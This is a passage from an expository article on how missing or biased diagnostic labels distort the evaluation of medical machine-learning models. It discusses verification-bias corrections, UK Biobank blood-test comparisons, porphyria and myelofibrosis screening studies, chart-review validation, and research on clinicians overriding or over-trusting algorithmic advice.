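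The correction is valid only if the scan result alone determines who has a biopsy, apart from chance. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that the data at hand cannot be used to test whether unrecorded reasons also played a part. Suppose doctors chose 40 of the 400 people with normal scans for a biopsy because they had lost weight, and only 2% of the other 360 had cancer. About 12 people with normal scans would then have cancer instead of 50, and the sensitivity would be about 85%, much closer to the uncorrected figure than to the corrected one.

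If the records show why some patients were tested and others were not, a team can use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result several times with plausible values based on everything known about the patient. The differences between the filled-in versions show some of the uncertainty. If the records don't show the reasons, de Groot and colleagues suggest calculating how much the estimated accuracy would change under different assumptions about them.

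The correction can also be very unstable. In the example, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the number of cancers found after normal scans, which was five. It would be 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUC of 0.750. In the simulation, 10% of people had the reference test, and high scorers were much more likely to have it. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC was right on average, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.577 and 0.860. They compare this precision to that of a fully verified study of 100 people.

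They also recalculated a published study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which had reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. No biopsy had found cancer in a man with a PSA level below 0.9. A single cancer found below that level would have lowered the corrected AUC to about 0.78. Any screening programme that works well will have this problem, because few people with low scores have the disease and few of them get the reference test.

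### Weighting the tested patients

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same correction. In the scan example, each of the 40 people who had a biopsy after a normal scan would count as ten. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) measure a classifier's accuracy this way in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, weighting each tested patient by the inverse of their probability of being tested.

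One simulation used 10,000 patients and a model with a true AUC of 0.84. The AUC among tested patients was 0.68 when doctors mostly tested patients whose disease status was hard to predict, and 0.91 when they mostly tested those whose status was easy to predict. Weighting brought both figures back to 0.84.

They also simulated cases where the chance of being tested depended on whether the patient had the disease. The AUC stayed at 0.84, but precision, the share of flagged patients who had the disease, appeared to be 0.61 when healthy people were more likely to be tested and 0.86 when ill people were. The true figure was 0.75. The model's risk estimates were correct, but they looked too high in the first case and too low in the second. A good AUC among tested patients therefore doesn't establish that 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease.

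Weighting fixed these errors too, but Corbin and colleagues knew every patient's probability of being tested because they had set it, whereas a hospital would have to estimate it.

A hospital can control some of the testing, however. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether common blood tests would come back abnormal. In a simulated deployment, an alert advised doctors against ordering a test when its result was easy to predict. Removing these easy cases from the data made the AUC on the remaining tests up to 20% too low, which might have led a hospital to scrap a model that was working as intended.

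The proposed solution is to withhold the alert at random for a small share of the orders that would trigger it, such as 5%. At 5%, each result from an order with a withheld alert counts 20 times, and nobody has to guess why doctors ordered the test. This recovered the correct AUC in the simulations, though the estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts fell.

### Blood tests that no doctor ordered

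All these corrections are attempts to reconstruct missing test results. Jeong and colleagues instead used actual results from the blood tests that UK Biobank ran at enrolment, from 2006 to 2010, without needing a doctor to order them. They studied 186,449 participants whose GP records covered at least the year before enrolment. Results for each blood test were available for about 175,000 to 178,000 of them.

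The researchers used the usual HbA1c threshold of 48 mmol/mol (6.5%) for diabetes. For kidney disease they required two blood markers of kidney function to be low, and for anaemia a haemoglobin level below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. They then searched for any earlier sign of each condition in codes, participants' own reports and, for diabetes and anaemia, drugs.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
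|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a result in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| No record of the condition | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Share of these recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

Lack of testing explains only part of the delay. Most of the unrecorded participants later had the same blood test at their GP practice. Within a year of the first abnormal result there, 81% of those in the diabetes range had a diagnosis or treatment on record, compared with only 37% of those in the kidney disease range and 38% of those in the anaemia range. Some doctors may have decided that a borderline result needed no diagnosis. This is consistent with anaemia being on record within five years for 23% of people just below the haemoglobin threshold and 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below it, although that still leaves nearly half of the people with the lowest levels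 without a record.

Jeong and colleagues could also test the constant-labelling assumption. They used age, sex, GP visits, prescriptions and similar data to predict which people in the disease range would already have a recorded diagnosis. If recording were constant, the share with a recorded diagnosis would be the same at every level of the prediction. For diabetes, it rose from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest. Some of that rise may reflect care after diagnosis, since people with known diabetes see their GP and collect prescriptions more often. A classifier trained on recorded diagnoses can still learn from those visits.

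Deprived and non-white participants were also more likely to have their anaemia recorded, the opposite of what many developers would expect. Among people with anaemia-range results, anaemia was recorded for 45% of the most deprived fifth and 34% of the least deprived, and for 57% of non-white and 36% of white participants. Among those without a record, deprived and non-white participants were also more likely to get one in the next five years. Differences in severity did not explain this, and removing codes for inherited blood disorders, which are more common in non-white participants, reduced the ethnic difference only from 14 percentage points to 11.

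One analysis suggested that diabetes was recorded more slowly in non-white participants. So developers can't assume they know the direction of the bias, even within one country and one set of records. A developer who assumed that doctors under-record anaemia in deprived groups and adjusted the labels to compensate would have increased the error.

### How many cases the wrong labels cost

Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. They trained one set on recorded diagnoses, as most developers do, and another on the enrolment blood results of people with no recorded diagnosis. Both sets used the same information from before enrolment as inputs, without the blood results. The main models used gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees. The researchers applied each model to people it had not been trained on, picked the highest-scoring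 tenth, and counted how many had blood results in the disease range.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests per case found, random testing | 133 | 269 | 33 |
| Tests per case found, model trained on recorded diagnoses | 66 | 76 | 15 |
| Tests per case found, model trained on blood results | 49 | 58 | 11 |
| Cases lost by training on recorded diagnoses | **26%** | **23%** | **29%** |

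The models trained on recorded diagnoses still found at least twice as many cases as random testing. The loss was larger for clearer abnormalities, at 32% for people with an HbA1c of at least 53 and 48% for people with haemoglobin below 11.

The two kinds of model differed in their training patients as well as their labels, because the ones trained on blood results learned only from people without a diagnosis. To separate the two effects, a third set of models learned from everyone, with a positive label for anyone who had a recorded diagnosis or a blood result in the disease range. Models trained on recorded diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than this third set, so wrong labels explain part of the gap between the first two kinds, and the choice of training patients probably explains much of the rest.

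Simpler logistic regression models showed similar losses for diabetes and anaemia. They showed no loss for kidney disease at first, apparently because about 500 unrecorded cases were too few to fit a model with 627 inputs. The loss was 17% with 115 inputs.

The choice of training labels also changed who would be offered a test. For diabetes, the model trained on recorded diagnoses selected 26% of the non-white participants without a diagnosis and found 32% of the undiagnosed cases among them. The model trained on blood results selected 74% and found 89%. Both models found 18% of the undiagnosed cases among white participants, so the whole improvement came from non-white participants.

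About 3% of the non-white participants selected by either model had a result in the diabetic range, so selecting more of them was no less efficient. But HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar level, so some of the extra cases may reflect this difference more than diabetes.

For anaemia, the model trained on blood results found 43% of the cases among people under 55, up from 25%, and 23% of the cases among men, up from 12%. But for kidney disease, the share found among people under 55 fell from 12% to 4%, although this group had only 48 cases.

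### Testing a correction against real blood results

Jeong and colleagues had everyone's blood results, so they could also check a propensity correction, which adjusts scores for differences in the labelling probability. They estimated this probability, c(x), from the blood results and records together, then applied the correction to models trained on recorded diagnoses. The table shows the anaemia cases found per 1,000 tests, using the smaller set of 115 inputs.

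| Score | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a recorded diagnosis, uncorrected | 57 | 67 |
| Divided by c(x), the risk for all patients | 59 | 70 |
| Risk for patients without a diagnosis, w(x) | **74** | **81** |
| Model trained on blood results | 73 | 90 |

Dividing by c(x) helped little. The formula for people without a diagnosis recovered all of the loss with logistic regression and over half of it with boosting. It also helped for kidney disease, but for diabetes it clearly helped only with logistic regression.

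This is the best case for the correction, because a hospital would not normally have blood results from which to estimate c(x). A hospital that had them could train on them directly. When the researchers treated only a random 10% of the training participants as having blood results, direct training did as well as the correction for diabetes and kidney disease and better for anaemia.

### Waiting for later diagnoses

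A team without blood results might wait a few years and see which patients get a diagnosis. De Groot and colleagues describe a similar substitution in a study of a bedside test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most of those who passed had a phone call about a week later. However, 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the results, the share of cleared patients who had no fracture fell below both the reported figure and the 97% the study needed.

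Scoring models against later diagnoses can favour a model that predicts what doctors will notice, because those diagnoses depend on doctors. Jeong and colleagues trained another set of models to predict a diagnosis within five years and compared them with the models trained on blood results, using two ways of scoring. The table shows the AUCs for anaemia and diabetes.

| Condition and outcome used for scoring | Trained on blood results | Trained on later diagnoses |
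|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, blood result at enrolment | **0.710** | 0.628 |
| Anaemia, diagnosis within five years | 0.634 | **0.696** |
| Diabetes, blood result at enrolment | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| Diabetes, diagnosis within five years | 0.692 | **0.720** |

A team that judged its anaemia models by later diagnoses would have chosen the one trained on later diagnoses. That model was worse at ranking people by whether they had anaemia at enrolment than the boosting models trained on the other three kinds of label. Among the tenth of people it ranked highest, it found 68 cases per 1,000 tests, compared with 92 for the model trained on blood results. For diabetes, the choice would have made little difference because the two models found almost the same number of cases. Doctors record most diabetes within a few years, so a later diagnosis is a reasonable substitute for the blood test.

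A newly recorded diagnosis may also reflect disease that was already present. Among participants whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% already had an HbA1c in the diabetic range at enrolment. A model that seems to predict diabetes a year ahead may therefore be partly detecting existing diabetes.

### How far the blood results can be trusted

A single result in the disease range does not establish a diagnosis. Some participants had a second blood test at a repeat assessment in 2012–2013. Among those whose first result was in the disease range and who still had no record of the condition, the second result was also in that range for 70% for kidney disease, 43% for diabetes and 26% for anaemia. The diabetes figure is based on 23 people and the anaemia figure on 452. Many of the anaemia cases that the models found could therefore have been temporary. Borderline results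 are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models, because the losses were larger at stricter thresholds.

Jeong and colleagues tested their models only on UK Biobank participants, who are volunteers and are healthier and less deprived than the general population. People like the driver, who seldom see a doctor, may also be less likely to volunteer for research. The loss could well be larger or smaller in an ordinary GP practice. The researchers also could not tell how much patients would benefit from an earlier diagnosis, because that depends on what treatment would do for them.

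A hospital can get its own figures by testing a random sample of its undiagnosed patients, but it needs enough cases to measure an AUC with any precision. At the rates in this study, finding 100 cases would take about 3,300 blood tests for anaemia and 13,300 for diabetes. Testing a larger share of high scorers would find cases with fewer tests, but the hospital would still have to test some low scorers at random and give them large weights, so its estimate would depend on the few cases among them, as in the scan example.

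## From a flagged record to a confirmed diagnosis

Jeong and colleagues could check their models' predictions immediately, because UK Biobank had already tested everyone's blood. A hospital that runs a classifier on its own records gets only a list of flagged patients. To turn a flag into a diagnosis, someone usually has to read the chart, contact the patient and arrange a reference test.

Two research teams have tested patients whose records were flagged for acute hepatic porphyria, a group of rare inherited disorders in which the body cannot make haem (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin) properly and toxic by-products build up. Patients have attacks of severe abdominal pain, often with nerve damage or symptoms affecting the brain. About 1 person in 100,000 has symptoms and a diagnosis, and the average delay before diagnosis may be as long as 15 years. A urine test for porphobilinogen,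 one of the by-products, costs about $70, and the drug givosiran reduces the attacks, so finding an undiagnosed patient could do a lot of good.

### What a high score and a chart review establish

*Detecting rare diseases in electronic health records using machine learning* (Cohen, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 204,413 patients at Oregon Health & Science University. Only 47 had the code for acute intermittent porphyria. A medical student supervised by clinical experts read those 47 charts and could confirm the disease in 30. Some of the other 17 codes may have come from visits meant to rule porphyria out. The team trained its model with the 30 confirmed patients as positives and everyone else as negatives.

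The researchers removed inputs that would have revealed the diagnosis, such as porphyria tests and treatments. One was cimetidine, a drug for stomach acid, which an early model weighted heavily because a specialist at the hospital also prescribed it for porphyria. The strongest remaining signs included unexplained abdominal pain, nausea, pain medicines and frequent urine tests. A high score therefore meant a patient's record resembled those of the 30 known cases, partly in how often the patient had needed care. About 22,000 other patients had scores in the same range as the 30.

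Reading all 22,000 charts was impractical, so a clinically trained reviewer read the 100 highest-scoring ones with no mention of porphyria, no related code and no porphyria test. The reviewer judged a test "likely indicated" for four patients, who had a long history of abdominal pain, nerve symptoms and brain symptoms with no documented cause. The reviewer judged a test "possibly indicated" for 18 others, who had at least one of these kinds of symptom. Of the rest, 68 had another explanation or too few typical symptoms, and 10 had died.

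The review gave good reasons to test 22 people, but it could not establish that any of them had porphyria. Cohen and colleagues nonetheless describe the four in their conclusion as "thought likely to have AHP" (acute hepatic porphyria). They also point out that prevalence alone would predict only 0.002 cases among the 200 charts they reviewed, which included a second set of 100 that mentioned porphyria. That figure is an expected number of people with the disease, so it should not be compared with the number of people who ought to be tested.

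### From 22 patients to seven urine tests

Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, set out to offer the 22 patients a free urine test, first asking each patient's clinician for permission. The team could not reach a clinician for six patients, who had died or moved away. Of the 16 clinicians it reached, 13 agreed and three thought a test would be inappropriate. Of those 13 patients, four never replied, two dropped out after agreeing, and seven had the test. None of the seven had porphyria.

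The clinicians contacted at this stage knew the patients, so their agreement in 13 of 16 cases suggests that the chart review was sensible. However, a clinician who hears that a program chose the patient may agree too readily. This stage also removed patients for reasons unrelated to porphyria, such as a change of address, and the COVID-19 pandemic made people reluctant to visit a hospital.

The urine tests ruled out porphyria in seven people, but they are weak evidence about the model. When Hersh and colleagues tested how well it ranked known cases, its average precision was 6%. This is roughly the average share of true cases among the patients ranked at or above each known case. If 6% of the flagged patients had porphyria, seven tests would all be negative about 65% of the time. Seven negative results make it unlikely that more than about a third of such patients had the disease, but they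 are too few to distinguish 6% from zero. The hospital is also a specialist centre and may already have diagnosed most of the cases among its patients.

### Predicting referral and disease separately

For a patient to have a confirmed diagnosis of porphyria, a doctor must have thought of the disease and the test must have been positive. Bhasuran, Schmolly and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing diagnostic delays in Acute Hepatic Porphyria using electronic health records data*, modelled these two steps separately at two University of California hospitals. Their referral models compared 747 patients whom doctors had referred for testing with 99,849 who had visited for abdominal pain but had no referral. Their diagnosis model compared 72 confirmed cases with 347 patients who had tested negative. They deleted everything recorded from the date of referral or testing onwards, because later treatment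 can reveal the diagnosis. They criticise the Oregon study for not filtering by date.

The diagnosis model's training data included confirmed negatives, so it did not learn to treat untested patients as healthy. However, it learned only from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, the same limitation that misled the ECG models. The referral model gave some protection by excluding people unlike anyone doctors test. The team flagged patients only if they had at least a 10% chance of referral and at least a 50% chance of testing positive. This rule also meant the system could never flag a patient whom doctors would not think of referring.

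The researchers expected to find 14 new cases if a fifth of the flagged patients took part. Far fewer did.

| Stage | Oregon | California |
|---|---|---|
| Patients selected for follow-up | 22 | more than 400 |
| Researchers had permission or means to contact | 13 | 372 |
| Agreed to take part | 9 | 12 |
| Completed the test | 7 | 10 |
| Had porphyria | **0** | **0** |

Fourteen cases among a fifth of the flagged patients would be a rate of about 17%. At that rate, ten tests would all be negative about 15% of the time, so ten negative results are only weak evidence against the prediction. The ten volunteers were also fewer than 3% of the people contacted and may not have been typical.

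Even the reference test's result depends on when the patient takes it. Bhasuran and colleagues counted a past patient as a case only if the patient had high levels of the by-products and compatible symptoms at the time of the test. In their published methods, they do not describe timing the volunteers' samples to coincide with symptoms. A normal result between attacks may be weaker evidence against the disease than one during an attack.

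The researchers also estimated that their models could have identified 71% of known cases before the year of diagnosis, saving an average of 1.2 years across the whole group. But they had retrained the final models on all their data, including these patients, so the estimate is probably too favourable.

### How few flags are true when a disease is rare

In patients held out from training, the California diagnosis model identified 96% of those with porphyria (its sensitivity) and cleared 90% of those without it (its specificity). If a hospital used the model to screen a million people, with a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, it would flag nine or ten of the ten people with porphyria and about 100,000 people without it, so only about one flag in 10,400 would be true.

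The general formula is

share of flags that are true = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies the same error rates to three groups of 100,000 people. The prevalence in the second and third groups comes from the California data.

| Group | People with porphyria | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
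| General population | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | **1 in 10,400** |
| Patients with abdominal pain | 70 | 67 | 9,993 | **1 in 150** |
| Patients whom doctors tested | 17,000 | 16,320 | 8,300 | **2 in 3** |

At $70 a test, finding one case would cost about $10,500 in urine tests among patients with abdominal pain and about $730,000 in the general population. Even the $10,500 is probably too low, because the 70 includes patients who already have a diagnosis.

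In practice, the error rates would differ between the three groups. Doctors refer people who look as though they might have porphyria, and a model would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of people without symptoms. But for half the flags in the general population to be true, it could wrongly flag only about one healthy person in 100,000. Chart review can remove many of the false flags before anyone orders a test, as it did in Oregon, where 22 of the 100 charts remained.

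### Agreement with a chart reviewer

In the porphyria studies, researchers sought the strongest kind of confirmation, a reference test. Agreement with a chart reviewer, who can establish what the record contains, is weaker. Agreement with an indirect marker, such as genetic risk or a pattern of hospital costs, shows only that flagged patients resemble known cases in some other way. In five recent positive-unlabelled studies, the researchers relied on existing records or markers and ordered no new tests for the patients they flagged.

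Chart review works best when the question is whether something is written down. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records*, looked for self-harm that was missing from the diagnosis codes of 1,329,120 US veterans. While 1.9% had a self-harm code, the PULSNAR algorithm, which allows labelling rates to differ between subtypes, estimated that 10.5% had harmed themselves at some time. Four informaticists, working with a psychiatrist, reviewed the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, one at each percentage point of predicted probability from 1% to 97%. They found documented self-harm in 39, compared with the 48 the algorithm had predicted. Adjusting the predictions to match the chart review lowered the overall estimate to 7.9%.

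The reviewers sampled charts from the whole range of scores, so they could also find cases the algorithm missed. The reported precision and recall imply that documented self-harm appeared in 24 of the 48 charts the algorithm classed as positive and in 15 of the other 49. The adjusted estimate is less certain than it looks because the adjustment shifts everyone's predicted odds by the same factor, yet most uncoded veterans must have had low predicted probabilities, and few of the 97 charts came from that part of the range.

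The reviewers made mistakes too. The charts often ran to more than 500,000 lines, and each took between 25 minutes and two hours to review. In 11 of the 39 positive charts, at least one of the four reviewers missed the evidence. They also disagreed about whether punching a wall counted as self-harm. They could not find self-harm that a veteran had never mentioned to anyone, so the 7.9% is an estimate of documented self-harm only.

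Chart review is much less conclusive for a disease whose diagnosis requires a test. In *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, Sycz, Dabrowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a rare blood cancer that scars the bone marrow, using blood counts and diagnosis codes from 67 confirmed patients and 110,000 controls at ten Polish hospitals. Their best model, which simply treated the controls as negative, found 46% of the known cases, and 15% of the patients it flagged were known cases. Adding Elkan and Noto's method or the spy method raised the share of known cases found to about 60%, but lowered the share of flagged patients who were known cases to 9% and 7% respectively.

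Two panels of physicians then reviewed the records of 150 flagged controls. Five had confirmed myelofibrosis with no code for it, and biopsies had already excluded the disease in at least 41. For more than half of the 150, the panels could not determine whether the patient had the disease, because nobody had done the necessary tests.

A reviewer can find a biopsy result that a coder missed, but if no biopsy was done, the reviewer cannot work out from the chart what it would have shown. The abnormal blood counts that make a reviewer suspicious have many possible causes. The model flagged the patient because of the same counts, so the reviewer and the model may agree only because both treat those counts as signs of the disease.

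Strictly, the review shows only that between 5 and 109 of the 150 patients had myelofibrosis. The true number is probably near the bottom of that range, because the panels rated most of the undetermined patients as low risk. They rated 31 patients as medium or high risk, and the senior haematologist would have been comfortable arranging a follow-up visit for all of them, so, as in Oregon, the review had identified people worth testing.

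### Agreement with an indirect marker

In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a model on the records of 97,403 patients in Los Angeles, 4,250 of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. They set separate thresholds for white, African American, Hispanic and East Asian patients so that, in each group, the share the model identified as having Alzheimer's would match the share who had a diagnosis or a proxy for one, meaning a related code or drug. The model found 77% to 81% of the undiagnosed patients who had a proxy, while a model that treated undiagnosed patients as negative found 39% to 52%.

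These figures depend heavily on the choice of proxies. Among the undiagnosed patients whom the researchers counted as cases, 45% had a code for memory loss as their only proxy, and memory loss was also the model's second most important input. When the researchers left out sets of proxies that included this code, sensitivity fell to between 59% and 68%. Part of the original agreement therefore came from using the same information to flag patients and to check the flags.

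Genetic data avoid this problem because they don't depend on what a doctor wrote. The researchers calculated polygenic risk scores, which add up many small inherited risks, for a separate group of patients. Among white, Hispanic and East Asian patients, those the model flagged had higher average scores than those it didn't. Among African American patients, the flagged group scored slightly lower, possibly because the scores came from research on people of European descent. A difference in averages also can't show which flagged patients have Alzheimer's, since many people at high genetic risk never develop it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check the model by chart review.

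In *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data*, Vogel and Cordier (2025) used costs to identify sepsis cases that Swiss hospitals had not coded. They reasoned that hospitals treat the symptoms even when nobody records the diagnosis, so uncoded cases should have similar costs to coded ones for items such as intensive care and laboratory tests. They trained their models on 63,434 coded cases and 250,000 other hospital stays. The best method, AdaSampling, which repeatedly resamples the data to leave out records that are probably mislabelled, recognised 89% of the coded cases.

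Vogel and Cordier checked whether the total number of sepsis cases was plausible, but nobody reviewed the records of the newly identified cases. In earlier studies, chart reviews had found 2.4 to 4.1 times as many sepsis cases as had been coded. The coded rate in the Swiss data was 2.4%, and AdaSampling raised it to 6.6% or 9.2% at two of the thresholds they tried. Both increases are within that range. Two versions of the spy method gave rates between 17% and 83%, so the check exposed some bad models. But it could not show that AdaSampling had picked the right patients, because a random ranking would also produce a sepsis rate of 8% at the right threshold.

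In *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning*, Kumar, Moomtaheen and colleagues (2025) also had only totals to compare. They studied 3,342,044 insured Americans who had filled an opioid prescription. Only 1.35% had a code for opioid use disorder, but PULSNAR estimated that 5.08% had the disorder, close to the 2% to 5% in other studies. Insurance claims contain no clinical notes, so the researchers could not verify individual cases. Their classifier's AUC of 0.97 does not verify them either, because they calculated it after removing the uncoded patients whom PULSNAR had identified as probable cases. One of the classifier's main inputs was naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, which some people collect for a relative who uses opioids. The classifier could therefore flag the wrong member of a family, and the national total could still look plausible.

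## What clinicians add and when their review fails

A doctor could often correct the naloxone error by asking the patient whom the drug was for. The bus driver's GP can ask whether he is thirsty or gets up at night, which his record doesn't mention. She may also know why a test is missing. One patient refused it and another had it done privately last month, but the training file has the same blank for both as for the driver. And she can order an HbA1c to get the missing result.

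Doctors use information that models lack, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see its effect in their emergency records. In the data they set aside for checking, 266 of the doctors' tests for blocked heart arteries were positive. Taken at face value, the model's scores implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would produce another 2,738 positives, which the researchers considered implausible. Part of the explanation was that the doctors had seen ECGs that the model had not. Among patients with the same score, some ECG features predicted both whether doctors ordered a test and whether it was positive, so the doctors were using the ECGs well.

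Some patients also go untested for a good reason. A positive heart test leads to a stent or bypass surgery, and a very frail patient may gain little from either. A doctor who decides against the test may be right, but in the data her decision looks the same as an oversight.

### Overriding wrong scores

This knowledge protects patients only if clinicians act on it when a score is wrong. The best field evidence that people can do this comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 when making this decision. A program calculated the score from administrative records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, a worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

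A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros instead of the true values, so the program showed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the program had marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

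Visits to the families also supported the workers' choices. In that range of scores, the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose risk the program had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

The workers could compensate for the fault fairly easily, because many of the errors were small, and they had heard the call and could still look up the family's correct history in the county's database. The driver's false zero is harder to correct, because no other database records his blood sugar.

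The workers had also learned the job before the program arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained afterwards would do as well. A colonoscopy study reported in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. When doctors worked without AI, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become bowel cancer) was 28.4% before they had used AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed too.

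### When doctor and model miss the same patients

The hotline workers did not contribute to the error they corrected. A doctor who reviews a diagnostic model is less able to catch its errors, because the model's labels come from the past decisions of doctors like her. A GP who rarely suspects diabetes in men with back pain will find the model's low scores for these men reasonable.

Suppose 100 patients have undiagnosed diabetes. The model flags 60 of them, and a GP who reads every chart picks out 50. If her choices are unrelated to the model's, she picks 30 of the 60 flagged patients and 20 of the other 40, so together they find 80. If she looks for the same signs as the model, she might pick 48 of the 60 and only two of the others, so together they find 62. She then adds two cases instead of 20, but agrees with the model about 86 of the 100 patients instead of 50. A hospital that treated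 agreement as a sign of good review would therefore prefer a GP who finds fewer of the cases the model missed.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors make systematic errors in deciding which patients to test for heart attacks. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result. They trained a model with 16,405 inputs on some of the patients and used it to sort the rest by risk. When the model and the doctors disagreed, the researchers judged which was right by looking at tested patients' results and at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days.

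Doctors tested many people who were very unlikely to benefit. Testing cost about $90,000 per year of life gained on average, which looks like good value by American standards. But each year of life gained cost $1.35 million in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with $46,000 in the fifth with the highest. An estimated 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for cost-effectiveness.

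Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. A small number of the untested patients had the very highest scores, and 15.6% of them had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 1.1% of all untested patients. Under widely used clinical rules, a risk of 2% is enough to consider testing.

Among high-risk untested patients who did not even have an ECG, 4.3% had a cardiac event. Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in these patients. If they had recognised it but judged the patients unfit for treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps with other decisions about care.

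High-risk patients died less often on shifts that tested more, which supports the same conclusion. Their death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower, which is very large for such a small difference in testing. In one comparison, the shifts that tested most tested 19.9% of high-risk patients, and those that tested least tested 16.8%. Chance or other differences between the teams may account for some of the difference in deaths.

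The researchers also found both kinds of error beyond one hospital, in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients (mostly Americans over 65), and classed 52.6% of tests as unnecessary. In an earlier analysis of Medicare claims, Abaluck, Agha and Kabrhel also found that doctors did not use the information available to them to direct tests to the patients at highest risk.

Doctors seem to rely on too few signs. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared simple and complex models, the model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the model that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain.

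A model trained on recorded diagnoses, with untested patients counted as healthy, would learn these habits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model could depart from them because it learned from test results and from cardiac events in untested patients. But review can bring the habits back. If such a model flags a woman with nausea and no chest pain, a doctor who looks for chest pain may reject the flag, and the rejection is final if the system requires the doctor's sign-off.

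A doctor can also mistake her own opinion for independent support. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows that a model's predictions can improve without adding anything to clinicians' existing judgement, because the record contains traces of what they did. Suppose 5% of men with records like the driver's have diabetes. The driver tells his GP he is always thirsty, which multiplies his odds of diabetes by five and raises his risk to 21%, so she orders an HbA1c.

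The test order goes into the record, and the model raises the driver's score from 5% to 21%, because doctors mostly order the test for men like him when they suspect diabetes. If the GP takes the rise as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by five again and arrives at 57%, even though nobody has learned anything about him since he mentioned his thirst.

### Trials of faulty advice

Doctors also accept wrong advice from machines when the evidence against it is in front of them. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Researchers have mostly studied it with vignettes, short descriptions of patients for whom the right answer is known. The advice usually came from chatbots or image models, seldom if ever from positive-unlabelled classifiers, so a clinic can't use these trials to estimate how often its GPs would accept a wrong diabetes score.

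In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of acute respiratory failure in patient vignettes. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If both effects stayed the same in practice, AI predictions would lower accuracy overall once more than about a fifth of them came from the biased model.

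Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions, which regulators had recommended as a safeguard. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients.

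Training doctors about AI may not be enough to ensure that they catch its errors. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered suggestions and gave the other half suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

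Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with partly wrong ones, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the three vignettes without them, they lowered scores on the others by about 28 points.

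Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

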